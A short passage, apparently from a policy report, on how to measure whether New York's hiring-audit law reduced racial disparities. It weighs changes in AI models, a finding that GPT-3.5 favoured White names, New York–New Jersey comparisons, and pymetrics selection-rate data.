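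Researchers would also have to separate the law's effect from changes in the software. In the 14-model hiring experiment, GPT-3.5 favoured White names, while a 2026 OpenAI model showed no significant gap. An employer that switched from the older model to the newer one might report a smaller disparity even if it had never commissioned an audit. Comparing New York employers with similar New Jersey employers that use the same vendors would help account for such changes.

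The published audits don't compare selection rates before and after New York began enforcing its law in July 2023, but vendors may already hold the records needed to do so. The pymetrics data include selection rates by race for individual jobs but end in December 2022. To make the comparison, researchers would need the same kind of records from July 2023 onwards, with each job's location.
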